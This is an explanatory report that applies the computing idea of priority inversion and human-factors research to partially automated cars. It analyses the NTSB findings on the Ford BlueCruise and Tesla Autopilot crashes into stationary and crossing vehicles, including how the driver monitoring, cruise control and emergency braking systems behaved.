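# Priority inversion in human-machine control of partially automated vehicles

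## What priority inversion means and how a partially automated car divides the driving task

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays ready to take over. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot both work this way. The machine does most of the physical work, but the person is still the driver and must handle whatever the machine misses.

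In a partially automated car, priority inversion means a division of work that leaves a driving task with whichever of the driver and the automation is worse placed to do it, or that lets one block the other when the other should act. The phrase comes from computing. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have described much the same problems under other names since the 1950s, and "priority inversion" is not a standard term in their field. The term is useful only where it identifies something that the ordinary explanations of a crash (drink, speed, a phone, misuse of the system) leave out.

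### Priority inversion in computing

A processor usually has more tasks waiting than it can run at once. The scheduler, the part of the operating system that allocates processor time, lets a higher-priority task that is ready to run interrupt a lower-priority one. Problems can start when two tasks share something that only one may use at a time, such as a block of memory. The first task to need it locks it, and any other task that needs it must wait until the lock is released, whatever its priority.

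Suppose that three tasks, Low, Medium and High, share one processor. Low starts at 0 milliseconds, and at 1 ms it locks a resource that it needs for 4 ms of work. At 2 ms High becomes ready, with a deadline at 12 ms, and interrupts Low. At 3 ms High tries to lock the same resource but has to wait because Low still holds it. Low resumes with 3 ms of its locked work left, so it will release the resource at 6 ms if nothing interrupts it again. So far, High's wait is a normal result of sharing a resource.

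At 4 ms, however, Medium becomes ready. Medium doesn't need the resource, but it outranks Low, so the scheduler runs it for the full 20 ms it needs. Low gets the processor back at 24 ms and releases the resource at 26 ms. High then does its remaining 5 ms of work and finishes at 31 ms, long after its deadline. High spent 23 ms waiting, and for 20 of those the processor was running Medium, a lower-priority task.

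The usual solution is priority inheritance, which Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky analysed in a 1990 paper. While High waits for the resource, Low runs at High's rank, so Medium can no longer interrupt it. Low finishes its locked work at 6 ms and returns to its old rank, and High meets its deadline.

| | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Low releases the resource | 26 ms | 6 ms |
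| High's wait for the resource | 23 ms | 3 ms |
| High finishes (deadline 12 ms) | 31 ms | 11 ms |
| Medium finishes | 24 ms | 31 ms |

With this fix, the medium-priority task finishes later, as its rank implies. The best-known case of priority inversion occurred on Mars in 1997, when the Pathfinder lander's computer kept resetting itself because the inversion had made an important task miss its deadline.

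### How far the comparison with driving goes

In a car, the shared resource is the steering, brakes and accelerator, which both the driver and the machine can operate. Keeping a steady gap to the car in front is routine, while stopping short of a stationary lorry is urgent. When a routine input overrides an urgent one, as when a driver's foot on the accelerator cancels braking that the car has begun, the situation fairly closely resembles the computing fault.

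The analogy with computing extends only a little further. In software, a programmer ranks every task and the scheduler enforces the ranking. A car has a collection of local rules, each of which engineers wrote for a particular kind of conflict. For instance, touching the brake pedal switches off cruise control. The car has no declared ranking of driver over machine or of hazard over comfort, and no scheduler to arbitrate between driver and machine.

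Attention is an even worse fit, because a lock is either held or free and the operating system records which, while a driver's attention comes in degrees and can drift without any outward sign. A driver monitoring system uses a camera or steering-wheel sensor to check whether the driver is attending, but it can measure only gaze or grip and has to infer the rest.

Priority inheritance also has no human counterpart. The scheduler can promote a task instantly, and an interrupted task resumes exactly where it left off with its memory intact. A driver needs time to take over, and a warning chime gives no information about the previous half-minute of traffic. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* says people take a fraction of a second at best to start responding to a visible event, and tens of seconds when the situation calls for thought. The warm-up can be longer in industrial control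 rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators running a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

The term also fits driving poorly for a more basic reason. In the example, the processor can run all three tasks equally well, and only their order is wrong. A driver and a car have different abilities, so much of what is called priority inversion in driving is a task assigned to the one less able to do it. A programmer would not call that priority inversion, because neither is blocking the other.

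### The SAE levels and the Level 2 split

Most of the industry uses a scale maintained by the engineering standards body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, for systems that perform part or all of the "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task consists of steering, controlling speed, and noticing and reacting to what is on the road, but not deciding whether, when and where to travel. An early SAE summary sheet, *automated driving*, set out the levels by who steers, who monitors the road and who is the fallback, and these distinctions are still useful.

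| Level | Steering and speed | Hazard detection and response | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
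| 5, Full Driving Automation | System, in all conditions | System | System |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's presentation slides on the difference describe the Level 2 driver's role as "Object and Event Detection and Response", which includes supervising the automation and responding to vehicle failures that the system does not manage. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, and the person responds to its requests and to such failures. A Level 2 driver cannot rely on receiving a request and is responsible for noticing an impending collision even if the car gives no warning.

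The table simplifies one cell. A Level 2 system does detect some things, since it could not follow a lane or another car otherwise. In an earlier edition of the taxonomy, SAE International (2016) credited Level 2 with "limited" detection and response, tied to controlling the vehicle's motion, and reserved complete detection and response for Level 3 and above. The vocabulary entry *level 2 driving automation*, which follows an international standard, describes the driver as "completing" the detection and response. The driver must therefore handle whatever the system does not, but the system's limits depend on the sensors, the software version and the weather, and the driver cannot see those limits by looking at the road. Someone whose car has slowed for a hundred slower cars has some reason to expect it to slow for a parked one, but it may not.

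The driver's other duties are just as open-ended. *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide from the law firm Simmons Wavelength, lists them for Level 1, and Level 2 keeps the same scheme. The driver does whatever part of driving the system does not, supervises the system, intervenes as necessary for safety, decides whether switching it on is appropriate, and takes over the entire task immediately whenever needed. The system, in turn, must disengage immediately when the driver asks.

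Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not responded enough. Because it acts only momentarily, it does not raise a car's automation level. In a typical Level 2 car, the driver, the adaptive cruise control that keeps the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the emergency system can therefore all apply the brakes.

### Why "easy" differs for people and machines

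Giving hazard detection to the person seems sensible at first because people are good at seeing. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but extremely hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it.

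For example, almost any driver who sees a lorry stopped across a lane knows at once what it is and that the car must stop. Software has to determine from camera pixels or radar echoes that the shape is solid, that it is stationary, and that it is in the lane rather than beside or above it. The paradox explains why a designer might regard looking out for lorries as the easy part and leave it to the human. It cannot show that any particular car will miss a lorry, because Moravec was describing the machines of the 1980s and computer vision has improved enormously since.

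But recognising a stopped lorry once is a different task from watching for one for hours. Vigilance experiments going back to Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s led Bainbridge to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. The figure does not transfer directly to a motorway, where plenty happens, but most of that is traffic the car is already handling. The hazards that the car will not handle, and that the driver is there to catch, may be very rare. If a system needed the driver to intervene once in 30,000 kilometres, someone who drove 15,000 kilometres a year would have to intervene once every two years.

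A car that drives itself reliably also changes what the person does. In a driving experiment reported in *Adaptive automation*, participants who had an automatic backup looked away from the driving scene more than those without one. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, stress that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel do not prove effective monitoring, because the driver must also understand that the situation calls for action.

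### Fitts's list and the leftover tasks

Function allocation means deciding which jobs a person does and which a machine does. Its founding document is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly to control signals, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

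Applied to driving, the list closely matches the division of work at Level 2. The machine handles smooth, quick, repetitive control, while the person handles patterns and judgement. This division is weak in an emergency, which requires abilities from both columns. Somebody has to recognise the lorry, which takes pattern recognition and judgement, and then brake hard within a second or two, which takes a fast and forceful response. Dividing the task strictly by ability would therefore require a handover from person to machine between recognising the lorry and braking.

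Critics have attacked the list for decades because it treats the allocation as fixed and ignores the setting. The most important criticism for driving comes from Merat and Louw, who argue that such lists describe people and machines at their best, and neither stays at its best indefinitely. They also doubt that designers follow any such list in practice. They say the rapid spread of automation leaves people with whatever machines cannot yet do, which human-factors writers call the "leftover approach".

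### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem of leftover tasks from the operator's point of view. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, yet leave behind the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of duties, often with little support for performing them.

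A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time the automation fails. A failure is also likely to require unusual actions, which take more skill than average. Bainbridge therefore remarked that automation can make the hard parts of a task harder by removing the easy parts. In a car, the easy parts are steering and speed control, and doing them also keeps the driver aware of what is happening on the road.

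Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A Level 2 car that does not register a stationary vehicle keeps driving smoothly, which makes the failure very hard to notice.

Bainbridge's argument about time is the most relevant to driving. She thought manual recovery was acceptable where a process can run unattended for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where failures develop within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it costs, and that the process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres a second, so a stationary lorry that comes into view 150 metres ahead leaves roughly five seconds to react and brake. By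 Bainbridge's test, that is fast enough to require an automatic response, but Level 2 makes the driver responsible. The defence of Level 2 is that a driver, unlike her control-room operator, can often see the hazard coming before the machine has failed to respond to it. This holds only if the driver is watching the road and does not wait to find out whether the car will react.

### Wiener and the alarm that replaces the watcher

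Aviation faced the same difficulties earlier. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, distinguished between automating control, where the pilot monitors the computer, and automating monitoring, where the computer monitors the pilot. Designers can do either independently. Adaptive cruise control with lane-centring automates control, and emergency braking automates monitoring. A Level 2 car with a driver-facing camera combines the two, so the driver and the machine monitor each other.

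Wiener and Curry asked when operators come to rely on a warning system as the primary device rather than a backup, and whether that is sound. Human-factors writers credit Earl Wiener with naming this habit "primary-secondary task inversion" in 1985. Pilots should monitor the aircraft themselves, with the alarm as a backup in case they miss something. Over time, they come to wait for the alarm instead, which leaves it as the only safeguard.

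Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, illustrate the habit with a 1988 accident. An airline crew chatted about unrelated matters before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The system meant to warn them of that mistake was not working that day, and the crash killed 14 people. Casner and Hutchins see the same habit forming in cars, where drivers over-rely on some alerts and ignore others.

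Reliability adds to the problem. In the abstract of *Cockpit Automation*, another paper from the same year, Wiener (1985) suggested that cockpit equipment was so dependable that it was questionable whether pilots could monitor it effectively. Wiener and Curry had earlier singled out intermediate reliability as the insidious case. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect failures and become adept at handling them, while very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment between these extremes works well enough that operators trust it, but fails often enough to make that trust dangerous. Level 2 systems have plausibly been in this middle range for much of their history, though the reliability of any given system has to be measured.

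Drivers are mostly in a worse position than pilots, because airlines select and train their crews, two pilots can check each other, and an aircraft at cruising height usually allows more time to respond than a car in traffic.

### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer classification. They divided the functions of automation into four stages, modelled on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Slides from the National Academies describe the stages as filtering information, diagnosis, "what to do" and "do it". They add a second dimension, the level of automation, which is how much the machine assists at each stage, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another.

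To avoid hitting a stopped lorry, the car's sensors must detect it, and its software must then classify it as an obstacle in the car's path, decide to brake, and apply the brakes. A car that is excellent at the fourth stage can still hit the lorry because of an error at the second. To prevent the collision, the driver must then recognise the obstacle, decide to brake, and apply the brakes unaided, while the car continues to act on its own.

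The stages also show differences between cars at the same SAE level. A car that only holds its lane and its gap to the vehicle ahead is Level 2, and so is a car that chooses when to pull out across a junction, provided that the driver must supervise it. The second car automates decisions that the first leaves to the driver, so the driver's work differs, but both are Level 2 because the driver is responsible for detecting hazards in each. Merat and Louw object more broadly that such classifications, including the four stages, concentrate on what the system can do and neglect the user and how the two affect each other.

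### Three patterns

This report uses three patterns to compare crashes and designs in which the division of work may have been at fault. The grouping is provisional and is not established in the literature.

In the first pattern, the machine makes the judgements and the person watches for things that people see easily. For example, a car chooses when to turn at a junction while the driver stands ready to veto the choice. Someone who is driving can easily see a red light or a cyclist, but a supervisor must also work out whether the car has seen it. Often the only way to find out is to wait. Waiting uses up stopping distance, but a driver who never waits is effectively driving the car themselves.

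In the second pattern, which Bainbridge described, the machine does the routine control and the person must make the emergency judgement, with little warning and after long stretches of having little to do. Crashes into stationary vehicles on fast roads, such as those involving BlueCruise and Autopilot, are the obvious candidates for this pattern.

The third pattern is blocking, where one party could act but the other party, or a rule built into the car, stops it. Merat and Louw, following Frank Flemisch and colleagues, distinguish responsibility, which is what a party must answer for, from authority, which is what it may do. Blocking is harmful when the party with authority understands the hazard less well than the other. It can also help the driver. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, describes how anti-lock brakes and electronic stability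 control override the driver's braking when the vehicle becomes unstable, which helps the driver keep control. The difficult cases are those in which neither party should always have the final say. Merat and Louw ask, for example, whether a system that is working properly should hand control to an impaired driver who asks for it.

The patterns can overlap in one crash, and a crash that fits one of them may still have another cause. A speeding driver might have hit the same lorry in a car with no automation. Assessing each crash means asking who had the task, who could detect the hazard, who could act, and whether dividing the task differently would have changed the outcome. Impairment and distraction make the last question hard to answer, because they are failings of the driver but also conditions that a designer who relies on a human supervisor can expect.

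## Stopped and crossing vehicles: the Ford BlueCruise and Tesla Autopilot crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars hit stationary vehicles on American motorways at night, eight days apart. Both drivers were using BlueCruise in its hands-free mode, which allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined the two crashes together in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The cars recorded where each driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash and, in one case, what the sensors registered in the last two. The crashes are therefore a good test of Bainbridge's pattern, in which the person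 must catch the rare emergency.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 pm, the first Mach-E hit the back of a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear line of sight to the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, and the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

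Another driver, in a Chevrolet with no cruise control, had already avoided the stopped Honda by changing lanes faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. She saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, by her own varying estimates, so her car had not been hiding the Honda from the Ford until the last moment. She remembered no lights on the Honda, but police found its hazard lights flashing, and a stretched bulb filament showed that a brake or parking light was on at impact.

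In the Philadelphia crash, at 3:16 am on 3 March, the second Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. It struck a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. One of those two drivers was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car, and both died. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The curve of the road gave a clear view of about 160 metres, or 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, and the Genesis may have blocked part of that view.

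In both crashes, the recorders show no braking and no evasive steering before impact, by the driver or by the car.

### Why the cars did not brake

Two systems in each Ford could have slowed it: adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, and automatic emergency braking, which is separate. A third, forward collision warning, could only alert the driver.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), and both Fords were travelling faster than that. A vehicle counted as stationary only if the sensors had never registered it as moving, which was true of the Honda and the Elantra. Even with perfect detection, the cruise control would not have slowed for them. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the speed cut-off.

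BlueCruise also allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver could have both hands off the wheel while the cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle. The speed limit at the San Antonio crash site was within that range.

Emergency braking had no such cut-off. According to the manual, it could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach. But it would brake only when the combined radar and camera data gave high confidence that the object was a hazard. The system scored its confidence from 0 to 5, and braking required a 5. The Philadelphia car logged the following as it approached the Elantra.

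| Time before impact | Vehicle registered ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 0 |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis leaving the lane. The forward camera never registered a threat, although an image it took one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres away, with what looks like a person beside it. The NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar alone, which the system may not have treated as enough to justify emergency braking. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and it is not known whether the warning sounded.

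Judging by the log, late detection seems more to blame than the strict confidence threshold. Even if the car had braked as hard as it could from the moment it detected the Elantra, 0.4 seconds before impact, it would have lost only 6 or 7 mph, because brakes take about 0.2 seconds to reach full force. A lower threshold would have helped only if the sensors had picked out the Elantra a second or more earlier.

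The explanation for the San Antonio crash is less certain because the module that should have stored the same data recorded nothing. Other recorders show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it, but they do not show what the radar and camera had detected.

Drivers could also use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. The NTSB reasonably criticised this, since it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be watching less closely. Neither driver in these crashes had switched the braking off, so this option played no part in them.

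### False braking and missed vehicles

Ford set the 65 mph cut-off because its engineers were concerned that the system would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles and brake unnecessarily, which can cause a crash with the traffic behind. At higher speeds, the system has to identify its target from further away and is more likely to select the wrong one.

Radar makes the problem worse. It is very good at measuring how fast something is approaching, so it can separate a car travelling at 60 mph from the background. But a stopped car and the sign above it approach a moving car at the same speed, so radar cannot use speed to tell them apart. Cruise control that ignores objects it has never detected moving therefore ignores stopped cars as well as bridges and signs.

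Stopped vehicles are also rare, which adds to the difficulty. In an invented example, a car passes 20,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and its software mistakes one in 1,000 of those objects for a stopped vehicle. The car would brake for nothing 20 times for each real hazard. The error rate would have to fall to one in 20,000 to produce only one false alarm per real hazard. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring more certainty before the car brakes, but the stricter system will also miss some real vehicles, especially dark ones at long range. Ford's cruise control was at the extreme of this trade-off above 65 mph, where it avoided false braking for stationary objects by never braking for them at all.

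One argument for this choice is that sudden braking on a busy motorway is dangerous, and drivers who often experience it may stop using the system or trusting its warnings. The cut-off also applied only to cruise control and left emergency braking as a backup. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of radar-and-camera emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these, at high speed and at night. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard.

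The Level 2 division of work may give manufacturers a stronger incentive to remove false alarms than to remove misses, even though a miss at motorway speed is usually much worse. The car is obviously at fault when it brakes for an overpass, but its failure to brake for a stopped vehicle counts as the driver's failure because the driver was supposed to be watching. Nothing in the investigation shows that Ford reasoned this way, and the company said its approach to false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

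The safety tests of the time also put little pressure on manufacturers to make cars brake for stopped vehicles at highway speeds. The most demanding of the three main test programmes tested braking for a stopped car at speeds up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E performed well in all three, but buyers could not tell from those results what would happen at 75 mph.

The trade-off also changes as sensors improve. A US standard due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to activate for stationary vehicles at speeds up to 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB estimated that if a car like the one in San Antonio, travelling at 74 mph, began braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) from the obstacle, it would hit it at about 39 mph. By the injury figures the agency used, the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to under 1%. However, the standard sets no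 minimum speed reduction above 62 mph, so a car could comply while slowing much less than in the NTSB's estimate.

### What the driver monitor counted as attention

Because the car could not respond, avoiding a crash depended on the driver and the driver monitoring system. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looked away for 5 continuous seconds, the system gave a first alert, normally a chime and a message. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the first alert was only a message there, and the chime came 3 seconds later. Further warnings followed, and eventually the car braked to walking pace or a stop. A glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

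At 74.7 mph, a car travels about 167 metres in 5 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes at least 57 metres. In a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked back at the road took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. The car would travel another 50 to 67 metres in that time, bringing the total stopping distance to roughly 107 to 124 metres. A driver could therefore look away with enough room to stop but not get the first alert until it was too late.

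In Philadelphia, the margin was smaller still. The Elantra was in clear view from about 160 metres away, and at 71 mph the Ford covered 159 metres in 5 seconds. A driver who looked away as the Elantra came into view would have hit it at about the moment of the first alert.

But the San Antonio driver did get alerts in time. The system warned him 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before, when the Honda was still about 267 metres ahead, more than twice the distance he needed to stop. The problem was that the system required so little of him. He was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station, and in the last 5 seconds he looked back and forth between the screen and the road.

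| Driver looking at | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 120 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 107 m |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 40 m |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 7 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 m |

He spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen. Each glance was shorter than 2 seconds, the maximum that the US regulator's guidelines recommend for in-car displays, and each look at the road reset the system's timer. Throughout, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Taking the earlier alerts into account, the NTSB calculated that he had been looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, expects a monitoring system to add up such glances and warn the driver after 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, resetting the count only after a 2-second look at the road. Such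 a system would probably have warned him again.

His looks at the road were too short to be much use, and he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." During the first look, the distance to the Honda fell from 120 to 107 metres, which would have made it appear about 12% larger. That growth was the main sign that the Honda was stationary, since a car moving at the Ford's speed would have stayed the same size. People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. In laboratory studies that the NTSB cites, people could often spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one, but they missed 57% of the hazards when only one clip in 100 did. A stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is far rarer than that.

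The Philadelphia driver defeated the monitor differently, probably without looking away. She received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, the system recorded her eyes as on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the system's camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

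Investigators tested how the system would classify a driver looking at a phone held up between her eyes and the road. They seated a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E, in the same position as the driver in the crash. When he looked at the phone, upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. When he looked at a marker on top of the wheel, with no phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The camera cannot see a phone held in that position because it is mounted below the phone and points at the driver's face. The test used one person in a stationary car, and it shows that she could have used a phone without an alert, not that she did. The NTSB never had access to her phone, and her records show no call at the time.

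Both failures support Merat and Louw's warning that having eyes on the road does not prove a driver is monitoring it effectively. There is also evidence that drivers learn how much inattention a monitoring system allows. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a study in which drivers got used to the sequence of warnings and found times to do other things. Requiring longer glances at the road would make this harder, but a driver can look at the road for 2 seconds while thinking about something else. A Swedish test-track experiment found that some drivers who see the obstacle still wait for the car to brake.

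### Alcohol, speed and Ford's reply

The Philadelphia crash has many other possible explanations. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She may also have been affected by cannabis. According to Newsday, prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. She was probably using a phone and was driving 27 mph over the limit. Without BlueCruise, she would still have been an impaired driver speeding through roadworks at three in the morning. Alcohol-related crashes account for about 30% of US road deaths, mostly in cars with no system like BlueCruise.

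Speed alone made a large difference. At 45 mph, the driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for nearly 8 seconds instead of 5, and the Ford would have carried well under half the energy into any collision. The Ford would also have been below the cruise control cut-off, and at a speed where its emergency braking had done well in tests. The NTSB concluded that the driver had an adequate opportunity to respond, but in its detailed analysis it said only that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time. It is uncertain whether an attentive driver at 72 mph could have avoided the Elantra, with the Genesis swerving ahead.

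The automation still had some part in this. It kept the car in its lane at 71 to 72 mph while the driver rested her forearms on the wheel and apparently held a phone, which is hard to keep up in a car that needs constant steering. The car also had a cruise control mode that follows the posted speed limit, but BlueCruise did not require it. The NTSB inferred that this mode was off because it allows at most 20 mph over the limit, and 72 mph was 27 over the roadworks limit of 45. That inference depends on the camera having read the roadworks signs. The car's map still had the normal limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed up to 75 mph. Either way, the design allowed hands-free driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

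The San Antonio crash is the better case for priority inversion because many of the usual explanations are missing. Police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, although nobody took a blood sample. He was driving less than 5 mph over the limit and had owned the car since it was new. The NTSB could not get the records for a second phone he carried, but the camera data show him looking at the car's screen, not at a phone. The remaining explanation is ordinary distraction by a navigation display, which happens in every kind of car.

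The NTSB attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, citing the driver's repeated long glances away, the alerts, and his evident familiarity with the system. This inference is plausible, since several studies the NTSB cites found that drivers look away for longer, and do more unrelated things, when using partial automation than when driving themselves. But overreliance is a state of mind, and NTSB investigators never interviewed him. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. No recording shows how he used the navigation screen when driving manually, so the crash data alone cannot establish whether he relied too much on BlueCruise or would have used the screen the same way without it.

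In a statement carried by ArcaMax, a Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment a key factor. Alcohol was a major factor in the Philadelphia driver's behaviour, but in San Antonio the impaired driver was in the stationary Honda. His impairment may explain why the Honda was stopped there, but not why the Ford hit it.

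Ford is largely right about defects. The NTSB found no mechanical fault in either car, and the cruise control did not respond to the stopped vehicles because Ford had designed it that way. The monitoring system also reset its timer as specified. The one apparent malfunction was in San Antonio, where the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. A search for broken parts will not find a poor division of work, because each part may be doing what its designers intended. The NTSB instead listed "implementation deficiencies", including the optional emergency braking and the generous speed allowance, and recommended that Ford and regulators make changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, can declare a defect. CBT News reported that the agency upgraded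 its own BlueCruise investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025.

If the Fords had been able to detect and brake for stationary vehicles at 75 mph, the outcome in San Antonio would probably have been different, because the Honda was in plain view for 12 seconds. Another option is to give the person more to do. Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane-centring because she knows she will get distracted. Someone who has to steer must look at the road fairly often, and the Chevrolet's driver, who was doing everything herself, saw the Honda and went around it. But one driver is weak evidence, and plenty of people in fully manual cars also hit stopped vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found that Nissan and BMW models with partial automation did not crash less than similar cars with only crash-avoidance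 features. This is evidence against a safety benefit, but it does not show that partial automation makes crashes more common.

### Williston and Delray Beach

Tesla's Autopilot had a similar record years before Ford sold a car with partial automation. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was doing 74 mph on a divided highway with ordinary junctions when it hit a lorry turning left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver died. The NTSB calls it the first fatal crash involving partial automation. Neither the driver nor the car had braked, though NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

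The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. At the time, Autopilot relied on steering-wheel force to judge whether the driver was engaged. This measure was crude because a person can rest a hand on the wheel without turning it, or turn the wheel without looking up.

The Tesla did not brake for a reason similar to the one in the later Ford crashes. Emergency braking systems at the time worked mainly for vehicles seen from behind, and a trailer seen from the side has a different shape. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said at the time that the radar filtered out anything resembling an overhead sign to avoid false braking. On radar, a high trailer with open space beneath it looks much like an overhead sign.

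Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at about 69 mph went under a lorry's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The lorry was again crossing a divided highway, neither the driver nor the car braked, and the Tesla's driver died. Homendy said the sequence closely resembled Williston. An important difference is that the driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash. Ten seconds is far too short for the slow loss of vigilance that Mackworth and Bainbridge described. If the automation contributed to the driver's inattention, it was more likely because he switched it on to attend to something else, or trusted it from the start.

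In both cases, the NTSB also held the lorry driver responsible for failing to give way. The NTSB criticised Tesla for letting Autopilot run on roads for which the company said it was not intended. Ford's hands-free mode improves this division of work because it runs only on mapped motorways with slip roads and no crossing traffic, so the driver does not have to remember where the mode may be used. However, those are also the roads where people drive fastest and least expect a stopped car. BlueCruise's hands-on mode is not restricted to these roads.

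Autopilot also had trouble with stationary objects. In January 2018, a Tesla in Culver City, California, was following another vehicle when that vehicle changed lanes. The lane ahead was now apparently clear, and the cruise control was speeding up when the Tesla hit a parked fire engine. Two months later, in Mountain View, another Tesla steered into a damaged crash barrier, killing its driver, who was playing a game on his phone.

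### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA was slower than the NTSB to find fault with Autopilot. It closed its inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without identifying a defect, partly because emergency braking was not then expected to handle crossing traffic. In August 2021, it opened a new investigation after a series of Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles, often at night and with warning lights or cones at the scene. The following June, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis (EA22-002). By then it had found that, in the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

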